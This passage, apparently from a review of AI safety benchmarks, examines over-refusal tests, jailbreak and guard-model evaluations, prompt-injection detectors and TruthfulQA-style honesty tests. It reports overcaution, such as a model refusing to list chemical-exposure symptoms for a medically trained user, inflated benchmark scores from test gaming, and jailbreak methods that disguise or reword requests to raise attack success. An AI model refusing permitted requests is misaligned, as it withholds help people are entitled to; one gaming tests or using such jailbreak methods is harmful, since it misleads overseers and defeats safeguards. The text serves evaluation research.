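| Model | Older harmless set (% refused) | Harder harmless set (% refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 8.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04 | 6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
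| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have the best scores on the old set and the worst on the new one, and the model that was worst is now the best. Anthropic read Sonnet 4.5's replies and found an explanation other than overfitting to the old prompts, which is what a reader might infer from the scores alone. The model treated long justifications as a possible attempt to deceive it. In one example, it refused to list the symptoms of chemical exposure for someone who had described their medical training at length, while Opus 4.6 answered. The old prompts gave the model little reason for such suspicion, so they could not have revealed the problem even if nobody had tuned a model to them.

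Opus 4.6's excellent score also needs caution because Anthropic had been experimenting with the harder prompts in the months before it released the model. If the developers used early results to correct over-refusal, the new set was no longer fresh for Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say in the system card whether they did, and it combines the rewritten styles into a single score. Results on the generated questions before rewriting would have been more useful here, since those questions differ from the old handwritten ones mainly in being new.

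A model can also pass a test on fresh prompts but fail on prompts of another kind. Barmina and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 27B to refuse supportively, holding back 500 prompts from the training collection. With a plain system prompt, the trained model refused all 500, while the original refused 90.6%. But the trained model's refusal rate had fallen to 17.0% on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which are worded like the suite's harmless ones.

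The model's refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts also fell, from 13.2% to 3.6%, so it had not become indiscriminately cautious. No one had tuned it to XSTest. It would have appeared safe on a held-out set from the training collection, because the problem lay in the difference between that collection and XSTest. An instruction in the system prompt, without further training, instead raised refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts from 59.0% to 78.5% and of its harmless prompts to 24.0%.

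### Jailbreak tests that researchers can rebuild

Refusal tests with undisguised requests saturate quickly, so much of the recent work on renewing safety tests concerns jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure that can produce a new set of jailbreak prompts whenever the old one is no longer useful. They ran existing automated attacks on four small open models to turn 200 HarmBench requests into a large pool of disguised versions. They then chose 500 prompts from this pool and tested them on models that had not been used to construct the set.

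The table compares average attack success on ten such models. For each set, it also shows how many pairs of models had distinguishable scores, meaning that their margins of error did not overlap.

| Prompt set | Average attack success (%) | Pairs of models told apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, undisguised | 18.4 | 75.6 |
| HarmBench requests in older public jailbreak templates | 27.4 | 75.6 |
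| WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised requests | 63.2 | 86.7 |
| New pool, 500 prompts chosen at random | 53.1 | 86.7 |
| New pool, 500 prompts that beat the most development models | 81.8 | 71.1 |

Attack success is 63 points higher on the strongest new set than on HarmBench's plain requests. About 35 of those points come from disguising the requests, since even a random draw from the new pool reaches 53.1%. The other 29 come from keeping the prompts that worked best. Both steps would raise attack success against any model, including one developed without HarmBench. The strongest set also distinguishes fewer models than the plain requests do, because its scores are saturated at the high end, with most prompts succeeding against most models.

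Choosing prompts because they beat four particular models could overfit the *test* to those models, making the prompts less effective against others. In a wider trial, attack success was above 60% on each of 13 held-out models, including larger, newer and specialised ones, and on ten of them it was higher than the average for the four development models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues also rebuilt the set without the Llama or the Gemma models, to check whether prompts developed on a family were unusually effective against its other members. Attack success on the four related models they checked changed by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

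Rankings were fairly stable when they rebuilt the set in other ways:

- Doubling it to 1,000 prompts switched one of the 45 pairs of models (τ = 0.956).
- Leaving out one family of development models switched two or three pairs (τ between 0.867 and 0.911).
- Building a new set with none of the original prompts switched four pairs (τ = 0.822).

The last figure is a useful baseline. Two jailbreak sets that were built the same way, and that no developer had seen, still disagreed on about one pair in eleven. If a replication of an older jailbreak suite disagreed with the original that often, chance could easily be the reason.

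This stability doesn't show whether models had overfitted to HarmBench, because every version of the set started from the same public requests. A model that had learned to refuse those requests could do equally well on every version. To test for overfitting, the team would have needed to run unpublished requests of the same kind through the same attacks and compare the results. The public requests were good enough for the team's aim, which was to build a test that stays difficult.

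### Old requests in new words

Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench's requests and raised mean attack success across ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%. The 3.86% figure evidently depends on the wording of AdvBench's requests, many of which repeat the same openly criminal phrases. It is therefore far too low as an estimate of how often a model would help someone with a harmful aim.

That is a different failing from adaptive overfitting. Suppose the models would refuse about 96% of all possible requests in AdvBench's blunt style. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be a fair sample of those requests, the adaptivity gap would be zero, and the entire change of nearly 84 points would come from rewording the requests. If the models would refuse only 80% of all possible blunt requests, about 16 points of the change would be an adaptivity gap. Golchin and Wetter's two averages would be the same in both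 cases, because their experiment doesn't include new requests in the old style.

A model whose developers never ran AdvBench could show the same jump if it had learned refusal from a collection of blunt requests, and such collections are common. Tuning to AdvBench might have made this dependence on wording worse, but showing that would require comparing models that were tuned to it with models that were not. A similar result across all models points more towards something they share, such as the usual style of safety training data.

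Some rewording has a smaller effect. SORRY-Bench comes with 19 systematic variations of its prompts, including persuasive framing and translation. Barmina and colleagues found that the original Qwen model complied with 17.1% of the basic prompts and with 25.4% on average across the variations. The size of the change depends heavily on who rewords the prompts and how hard they try to defeat the model, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of overfitting.

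### Attacks that go out of date

Unlike the photographs used to test image classifiers, jailbreaks change in response to the models they target, because attackers drop methods that stop working and look for others. A fixed set of jailbreaks therefore becomes outdated even if no developer tunes a model to it. Its score may still accurately measure resistance to the attacks it contains, even as those attacks become a poor guide to what people now try. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the distribution gap can grow every year while the adaptivity gap stays at zero.

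The older public templates in Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues' comparison have probably become less effective since they were published. They succeeded 27.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a random draw from the new pool, although both disguised HarmBench requests. The random draw is the fairer comparison because nobody had selected its prompts for success. Some of the 26-point gap may still reflect the effort put into the newer attacks, each of which a program had refined against a model. Some published attacks also remain effective, such as WildJailbreak, which succeeded 63.2% of the time.

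On OpenAI's in-house test of known jailbreaks, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, gave safe replies 99.5% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the category. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, did so 93.7% to 98.1% of the time. These scores are good evidence that known jailbreaks have lost most of their effectiveness against OpenAI's models, but they don't show how well the models would resist new ones.

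Overfitting and obsolescence are difficult to separate because developers deliberately train against published attacks. Training a model to resist a widely shared jailbreak protects it from everyone who copies that jailbreak, whereas memorising the answers to a maths test gives it no useful skill. The resulting score is misleading only as a measure of resistance to other attacks.

One way to distinguish overfitting from an outdated benchmark is to test models on attacks that circulated at the same time as the benchmark's but were never included in it. If a model resists the benchmark's attacks much better than the excluded ones, its developers have probably fitted it to the benchmark. If it resists both equally well but fails against recent attacks, the benchmark is out of date. Neither *SSP-Bench* nor *Jailbreak Distillation* includes this comparison, and both selected new prompts partly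 because they defeat existing models. Selecting prompts this way will lower scores whether or not there is overfitting. A replication meant to detect overfitting therefore has to use attacks from the original period, even though a test of current safety needs new ones.

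## Do safety classifiers do worse on prompts from new sources?

Companies use guard models to screen what goes into and comes out of a chat model. In two respects, guard models are more like ImageNet classifiers than chat models are. A guard model's safe-or-unsafe label is either right or wrong, so no second model has to judge whether a reply counts as a refusal. Tests of guard models also usually mix harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that flags everything scores poorly.

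A guard model's training is also closer to an image classifier's. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was trained on more than 1.19 million labelled examples, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Some came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to stop the model from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger. If guard models behave like image classifiers, new prompts of the same kind might lower their scores but should leave their ranking mostly unchanged.

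### Ten guard models on published and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 145 were new and 1,300 came from public collections (JailbreakBench, two sets of known jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant project). Young ran each prompt once on each model and used a program to sort the answers into "refuse" and "allow". Accuracy is the share of answers that matched the expected verdict, and Young breaks it down for nine of the models.

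| Guard model | Gap (points) | Published prompts (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 51.1 | 24.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 57.5 | 29.7 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 66.2 | 27.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
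| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91.0 | 33.8 |

The model that does best on the published prompts has the largest gap. Young says this is consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly through contamination, but acknowledges that it could also be because the prompts differ in kind.

With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error on those scores is about 8.2 points either way. The smallest gap, 6.5 points, is within that margin and the next smallest is barely outside it, but the gaps of 26 points and more are too large to be explained by chance.

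### The mix of harmful and harmless prompts

Young's dataset table gives a total of 1,445 prompts, but its rows add up to 1,545. The rows list 610 harmless prompts and the total line lists 510, a difference equal to the 100 harmless prompts in JailbreakBench. The reported accuracies fit 510, so those 100 were probably not tested. Without them, the published pool has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new pool has 135 harmful and only 10 harmless prompts.

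Such a difference can create a gap by itself. Take an imaginary guard model that correctly passes 98% of harmless prompts and catches 20% of harmful ones, whether they are published or new:

- Published pool: (0.98 × 500 + 0.20 × 800) / 1,300 = 50.0%
- New pool: (0.98 × 10 + 0.20 × 135) / 145 = 25.4%

The model behaves identically on both pools, yet its accuracy differs by almost 25 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B, a real model that scored 51.1% and 24.8%, closely resembles it.

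Young also reports each model's overall accuracy on harmless and on harmful prompts, which is enough to estimate the gap for harmful prompts alone. The estimates below assume that each model passed the ten new harmless prompts at its usual rate. Any other assumption would change each gap by less than nine points.

| Guard model | Harmless prompts passed (%) | Published harmful prompts caught (%) | New harmful prompts caught (%) | Gap (points) |
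|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 66 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 64 | 59 | 50 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97 | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 96 | 33 | 25 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88 | 83 | 44 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94 | 49 | 23 | 26 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 90 | 49 | 19 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 92 | 84 | 38 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91 | 91 | 30 | 61 |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts accounts for most of the gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B. It accounts for none of the gap for Qwen3Guard, which did equally well on published harmful and harmless prompts, so the extra harmless ones didn't raise its score.

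Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how small their gap is. This would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, but both wrongly flag about a third of harmless prompts. A guard model that flagged half of all prompts at random would have no gap.

### Different definitions of harm

The new prompts differ in kind from the old ones. A typical JailbreakBench prompt is a request for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. About half of the new prompts use a business or research framing. Across all models, the error rate was 97% on the business prompts and 77% on the research prompts, compared with 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories.

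Young takes the low error on JailbreakBench as evidence that developers optimised their models for public benchmarks. But the error rate was 57% on a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023, which had also been public for years, so publication alone evidently doesn't make prompts easy. The bluntness of JailbreakBench's requests explains the low error at least as well.

Some of the new prompts that models were supposed to refuse also look harmless. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. In others, an apprentice locksmith asks how lockpicking works, and someone asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model follows its own policy. None of Qwen3Guard's harm categories covers late refunds, so allowing that request would be correct under its policy, but Young would count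 it as an error. A shop might want its customer-service bot to refuse the request, but Qwen3Guard's developers didn't train it to do that.

Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Young mentions only "safe" and "unsafe" when describing how the program sorted answers. If the program didn't count "controversial" as a refusal, this would have lowered Qwen3Guard's score most on borderline prompts, which are more common in the new set.

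Another of Young's results fits poorly with severe overfitting. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only 1 point across seven phrasings of its instructions, which Young interprets as a sign that the model had learned general concepts of safety. This stability doesn't prove that, but it is odd that Young cites the same model as the clearest case of both general understanding and overfitting.

Mismatched definitions also affect other tests of guard models. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that Llama-Guard-3-1B scored zero on jailbreak prompts, and calls this "a taxonomy mismatch, not a model failure". Many of the prompts tell a model to ignore its instructions without mentioning anything harmful, and none of Llama Guard's 14 categories covers that. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a test with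 finer categories for the gaming platform Roblox. Some guard models that do well on familiar tests score below 30% on this one, though the test's creators also built a competing model.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) varied the source of the test prompts in a much better controlled study. It combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The data included AdvBench, HarmBench, attempts to extract passwords, attacks hidden in emails, and ordinary business correspondence. Fomin trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading.

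The measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the ratio of malicious to benign prompts or on the developer's threshold for flagging a prompt.

Researchers usually train a classifier on some prompts from each dataset and test it on others. When Fomin did this with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.997 on the datasets' official test splits and 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation. Fomin also trained on all datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means that the share of malicious–benign pairs in which the classifier rated the benign prompt as more likely to be malicious rose from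 0.3% to 8.8%.

The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (one small dataset was merged into another). If some classifiers generally give higher scores than others, combining them can lower the AUC even when each one separates its own prompts well. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem, though it depends on the alarm threshold.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, same source in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) | Gap (points) |
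|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and benign prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and benign prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| enron | Business emails, all benign | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset | Attempts to override instructions, and benign prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
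| safeguard | Manipulated context and benign prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's official test portion has only 116 prompts, so its small gap is uncertain. But the large gaps are far bigger than chance would explain. Fomin repeated the experiment with activations from three other language models and found AUC drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

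Leaving out a single dataset can understate the effect of a new source if a similar dataset stays in training. The classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests when only AdvBench was left out, and 42.8% of HarmBench requests when only HarmBench was left out. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the two together fell from about 70% to 45%. The two datasets lie close together in the model's activations, so training on one partly helps a classifier catch requests from the other.

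These classifiers had never been tuned against the missing datasets, so the distribution gap explains their losses without an adaptivity gap. They had no comparable loss on new prompts from familiar sources. A guard model may therefore do much worse on prompts from a new source even if its developers never overfitted to anything.

Other detectors show similar losses. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, one detector's F1 falls from 0.721 to 0.004 on jailbreaks from a different source. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector that learned from early jailbreaks and got worse as people invented new ones, so prompts can change over time even within a single source.

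### Shortcuts in the training data

Six of Fomin's 18 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier that recognises the format of the Enron emails can label them all benign without learning anything about attacks. A second classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

To find such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. Each feature has a weight in the classifier. The test compares a feature's weight w when all datasets are in training with its weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is missing:

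retention = the smallest value of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means that the feature stays useful whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, meaning that leaving out some dataset more than halved its weight. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. This share ranges from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

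Removing all 14 shortcut features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Single-label datasets don't fully explain it either, since the average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts more directly by changing the prompts. They trained similar classifiers on pairs of datasets, such as AdvBench and a set of ordinary instructions. Then they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A classifier using activations from Llama 3.1 8B labelled 99.5% of the original AdvBench prompts correctly but only 20.6% of the harmless versions.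 It flagged the rest as malicious, nearly all of them because they were still phrased like AdvBench. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to remove that phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

A method that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the activation classifiers on prompts from familiar datasets. The activation classifiers often failed on prompts from unfamiliar datasets. The Llama 3.1 8B classifier caught 41.7% of AdvBench requests after training on malicious prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, and 15.2% after training on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset. Fomin's classifier, which was trained on many more sources, caught 90.8%. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that varied training data helps.

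These results also weaken the earlier evidence from *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, which used a classifier on activations to argue that chat models still recognise harm after losing most of their refusals. The classifier's high score could partly reflect the phrasing of the harmful prompts.

Guard models that companies release are also sensitive to wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model rephrase replies without changing their meaning and checked whether six guard models changed their verdicts. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

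Pinneri and Louizos found that between 36% and 75% of the replies a guard model had confidently labeled unsafe had at least one rephrasing that it labeled safe. The reverse happened for fewer than 1% of the replies it had confidently labeled safe. The rates for unsafe replies are high partly because one changed label among several rephrasings is enough to count. They tested replies, not prompts, but if guard models are similarly sensitive to the wording of prompts, a new author's wording could lower detection even when the requests are the same.

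### Seen and unseen attacks in the same setting

To separate the effect of exposure to particular test items from the effect of a change of source, a study must vary the items and hold the setting fixed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to this. Liu compared the detection rates of 15 prompt-injection detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless inputs. These detectors are small classifiers that look for hidden instructions in the emails, web pages and database records that an AI agent reads.

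Liu searched the public training data of one detector, PIGuard, for text from the tests and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that plants attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half, and none of the test half appeared in PIGuard's data. PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks when Liu tested it on both halves and 95.1% when he tested it on the test half alone. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with attacks from another source, it caught 2.1%.

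PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts from another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in the product names of a simulated shop, so the 53 training texts and the nine new ones appeared in the same context. PIGuard caught 52.1% of attacks using the training texts and 55.8% of attacks using the new ones. With only nine new texts, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage for the training texts, but it shows no sign of a large one.

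Training on the form of the test inputs seems to matter far more than training on the attack texts. The best detector on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. A search for exact copies in five of its public training sources found no text from any of the benchmarks, though it could have missed paraphrases. The detectors' order on BIPIA was also unrelated to their order on AgentDojo (τ = 0.01), unlike the stable rankings of image classifiers.

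PIGuard's results concern contamination and similar formats, not adaptive overfitting. Neither Liu nor Young had records of developers choosing between detector versions by test score, and no study here isolates the effect of repeated benchmark use.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* documents one instance of choosing a setting by its test score. Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Across seven English tests of prompt classification, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports 90.0 because it uses whichever mode scores better on each test. In either mode alone, the model would fall just behind PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, at 87.0. The tests do follow different policies, as the Qwen Team argues, and a company that knows its own policy can choose a mode to match. But for prompts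 from an unfamiliar source, nobody can tell which mode will score better until someone labels the prompts.

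## Do honesty and truthfulness scores fall on new questions?

A truthfulness test, like a test of a guard model, has an answer key. Each question has its own right answer, unlike the prompts in a suite of harmful requests, so a model that has memorised the key can score well even if it would get other questions wrong. Inflated scores are therefore more likely in truthfulness tests than in refusal tests. The closest precedent is GSM8K, where several families of models did better than on newly written maths problems.

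Truthfulness also differs from honesty. A truthful model says what is correct, and an honest one says what it believes. A model that believes a myth from its training data and repeats it is honest but not truthful. A model that knows the US poverty rate but gives a lower figure because the user wants one for a speech is dishonest.

### How TruthfulQA's creators chose the questions

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. One question is how to get rid of skunk smell, and two of the wrong answers are to bathe in tomato juice.

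Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmark Inflation* that the questions' creators tested many drafts on a version of GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly. The creators then used the remaining questions as inspiration for new ones, which they did not filter. As expected, GPT-3 models do much better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. The filtering also makes complete replication impossible, because OpenAI no longer offers the version of GPT-3 used for it.

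TruthfulQA has been exposed to adaptive overfitting as well as leaks. The Tülu 3 team guided its work with an average score that included TruthfulQA. The test's creators acknowledge in a 2025 post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, that developers may aim for good results on the test or on similar questions when they design post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

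### Have models seen the questions?

Overlap checks have found up to 19% of TruthfulQA's items in public chat data, but that doesn't show which models trained on them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, looked for traces in the models themselves. Their experiment needed uncontaminated models to start from, so they checked 14 open models with three detection methods. Two models showed signs of having seen TruthfulQA, each by one method only:

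- **OLMo 7B** gave the questions a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled order, which a model that never saw the file would have no reason to do. The p-value was 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Among 14 clean models, there is about an even chance that at least one would cross that threshold by luck.
- **Gemma 7B** was good at filling in a wrong answer that the researchers had hidden. Its guesses scored 0.44 for overlap with the hidden text, and Sun and colleagues treated anything above 0.4 as contamination. But TruthfulQA's wrong answers often paraphrase one another, so a model can sometimes guess the hidden one from those still showing.

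The third method, which examines the probabilities a model assigns to the least likely words in a text, flagged no model on TruthfulQA. These results don't suggest that contamination was widespread among the 14 models, although all three methods can miss it.

Sun and colleagues then deliberately contaminated ten of the models. In the light version, they mixed three copies of a test with 20,000 general instructions and trained each model on the mixture once. In the heavy version, they trained each model on the test alone three times. The table shows how many points the models gained on TruthfulQA and on two other multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

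| Test | Gain after light training: range (average) | Gain after heavy training: range (average) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4 to 30 (18) | 13 to 54 (30) |
| MMLU | 2 to 16 (7) | 4 to 19 (9) |
| ARC-Challenge | 1 to 10 (5) | 2 to 40 (11) |

TruthfulQA was the easiest of the three to inflate, perhaps because the models had more room to improve on it. Its right answers may also have something in common, so that training on some of them helps with the others even if the model doesn't memorise each one.

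### Right answers that look different

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA pairs one right answer with several wrong ones, typically four or five. A test-taker can often rule out some of the wrong answers without knowing anything about the subject. For example, the two tomato-juice answers to the skunk question mean the same thing, so both must be wrong, because only one answer can be right.

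The creators responded with a version that has one right and one wrong answer per question. Models performed very similarly on both versions, and nearly all did somewhat better with two options. The creators concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the extra options much. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Random guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six, so models could do better on the new version even if they had exploited the extra options on the old one. The questions are also the same in both versions, so a model that had memorised the answers would do well on either.

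The two-option version has its own shortcut, because an answer's wording helps predict whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including its length, how many negations it contains and how much it hedges. Without seeing the questions, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. The count of negations matters most, and accuracy drops to 62.5% without it. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A language model that other researchers had trained on the answer options alone reached 83%, though it could also use knowledge about the world.

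Some of this is hard to avoid, because the questions concern misconceptions and the correct response to a misconception is often "No". The existence of a shortcut also doesn't prove that models use it. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern, which left 476 of the 790 and brought the classifier close to chance. The cleaned set ranked 14 open models in nearly the same order as the full set (τ = 0.827, or about 91% of pairs of models in the same order). Some agreement is inevitable because the full set includes all 476 pairs, but the shortcut evidently isn't the main reason these models' scores differ.

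Training on TruthfulQA is more of a concern. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on its answers, then tested them on 131 new misconception questions in which the *false* answer had the hedging, the extra length or the opening "No". A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full benchmark got 26.7% right, far below chance, because it had learned to recognise a style of answer. When trained on the cleaned set instead, it got 45.0%.

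A developer who trains on TruthfulQA, or on questions modelled on it, could therefore raise a model's score by teaching it that style. Testing the model on new questions in the same style wouldn't reveal this.

### New questions about misconceptions

Rewording the old questions, the easiest way to renew TruthfulQA, leaves models with much of the advantage of having seen them. Sun and colleagues tried 16 kinds of rewording on their deliberately contaminated models. Light contamination changed whether a model got a question right or wrong for 20.6% of the original questions, and for 16.6% after the most effective rewording, which changed the questions and the options and added new wrong options. Rewording can also make the answer key wrong. In one case, a program expanded "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer incorrect.

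Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions instead, without any help from language models. They limited themselves to TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category and to questions that the creators had not filtered with GPT-3. For each new question, they drew an old one at random as a template and matched its topic and sentence structure as closely as they could without repeating it. They called the result Retro-Misconceptions and rewrote it until it passed four checks:

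- **Difficulty:** Three models with training data from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets. The differences were 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3 points, all within the margin of error.
- **Machine comparison:** A language model trained to tell old questions from new ones was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
- **Human comparison:** People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.
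- **Similarity of meaning:** The questions within each set resembled one another to about the same degree.

These checks are stricter than those used for GSM1k. When Haimes and colleagues ran their comparison methods on 50 published GSM1k problems, they could distinguish those problems from the original GSM8k problems.

They then tested 20 newer models and found that some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. The drop was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Of the tests of safety-related behaviour, this one comes closest to a true replication, and these drops are larger than most of those on GSM1k. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored lower, whereas the strongest closed models showed little or no gap on GSM1k.

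In a poster with preliminary results, Haimes and colleagues singled out GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 1.1 for large gaps. Sun and colleagues also flagged a Gemma model, using an unrelated method. Together, the two results make contamination in the Gemma family more plausible than either does alone.

Haimes and colleagues conclude that any significant gap must come from "evaluation gaming", their term for whatever raises a benchmark score without a matching gain in real use. The evidence doesn't quite support that, because their difficulty check relies on old, weak models. They acknowledge that such models could miss a difference in difficulty, just as a primary-school pupil would get similar marks on two mathematics exams that differ only in their university-level questions. They tried to compensate by giving the models worked examples, a helpful prompt and more than one guess, but these remained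 much less capable than GPT-4.

The new questions may also be harder for capable models, because each had to concern a misconception that TruthfulQA didn't already cover. If TruthfulQA had used up the best-known misconceptions, the replicators would have been left with more obscure ones. A capable model will have been trained on many articles debunking a famous myth and few debunking an obscure one, so it would do worse on the new set even if it had never seen TruthfulQA. An old model that repeats famous and obscure myths alike would score about the same on both sets. The best control would be a recent, capable model whose developers had kept TruthfulQA out of its training data and never used TruthfulQA scores, but the study included no such model.

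An earlier study shows how much the result depends on the new questions. In *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, Haimes, Philippon and colleagues built two small question sets to imitate TruthfulQA and tested whether the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 carried over to them. Their preliminary finding was that GPT-4 might have avoided the problem, but the later study, with more thoroughly matched questions, found a gap of 11.1 points for GPT-4.

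If the gaps are real inflation, their cause is still unclear. Haimes and colleagues compared three of the gaps with results from another team, which had hidden a wrong answer in each TruthfulQA question and counted how often a model reproduced it exactly. Mistral 7B did so for 15% of questions, GPT-4 for 12% and ChatGPT for 10%. Mistral 7B also had the smallest gap of the three, though one would expect it to have the largest if memorised text explained the differences. Three models are too few to rule memorisation out, and the other team may have tested different versions. The gaps could also come from training on similar questions that included some of the same misconceptions. Or they could come from choosing between versions of a model by their TruthfulQA scores, which is the only one of these three causes that is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense.

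Retro-Misconceptions questions can also end up in training data. Parts of the dataset went online in January 2024, so it is a fair test only for models whose training data ends before then.

A revised edition of a truthfulness test can also change scores by correcting the answer key. Suppose the old key wrongly marked a myth as true. When the mistake is fixed, a model that had memorised the key loses a point, while a model that answered correctly gains one. Corrections could therefore raise some scores and lower others even if the questions are no harder. Haimes and colleagues advise replicators to include the same kinds of mistakes as the original test, at a similar rate, so that the effect of corrections isn't confused with score inflation. Anyone who wants to publish a corrected edition can instead rescore the models' old answers with the new key. Any change at that step is due to the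 corrections, and only a further drop on new questions could be due to overfitting.

### Scoring a lie against the model's own belief

TruthfulQA measures knowledge as well as truthfulness, and the most capable models now get most of its highest scores. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately, by testing whether a model will contradict its own belief under pressure.

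Each MASK example concerns a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for example a request to write a press statement for a client who would benefit from the falsehood.
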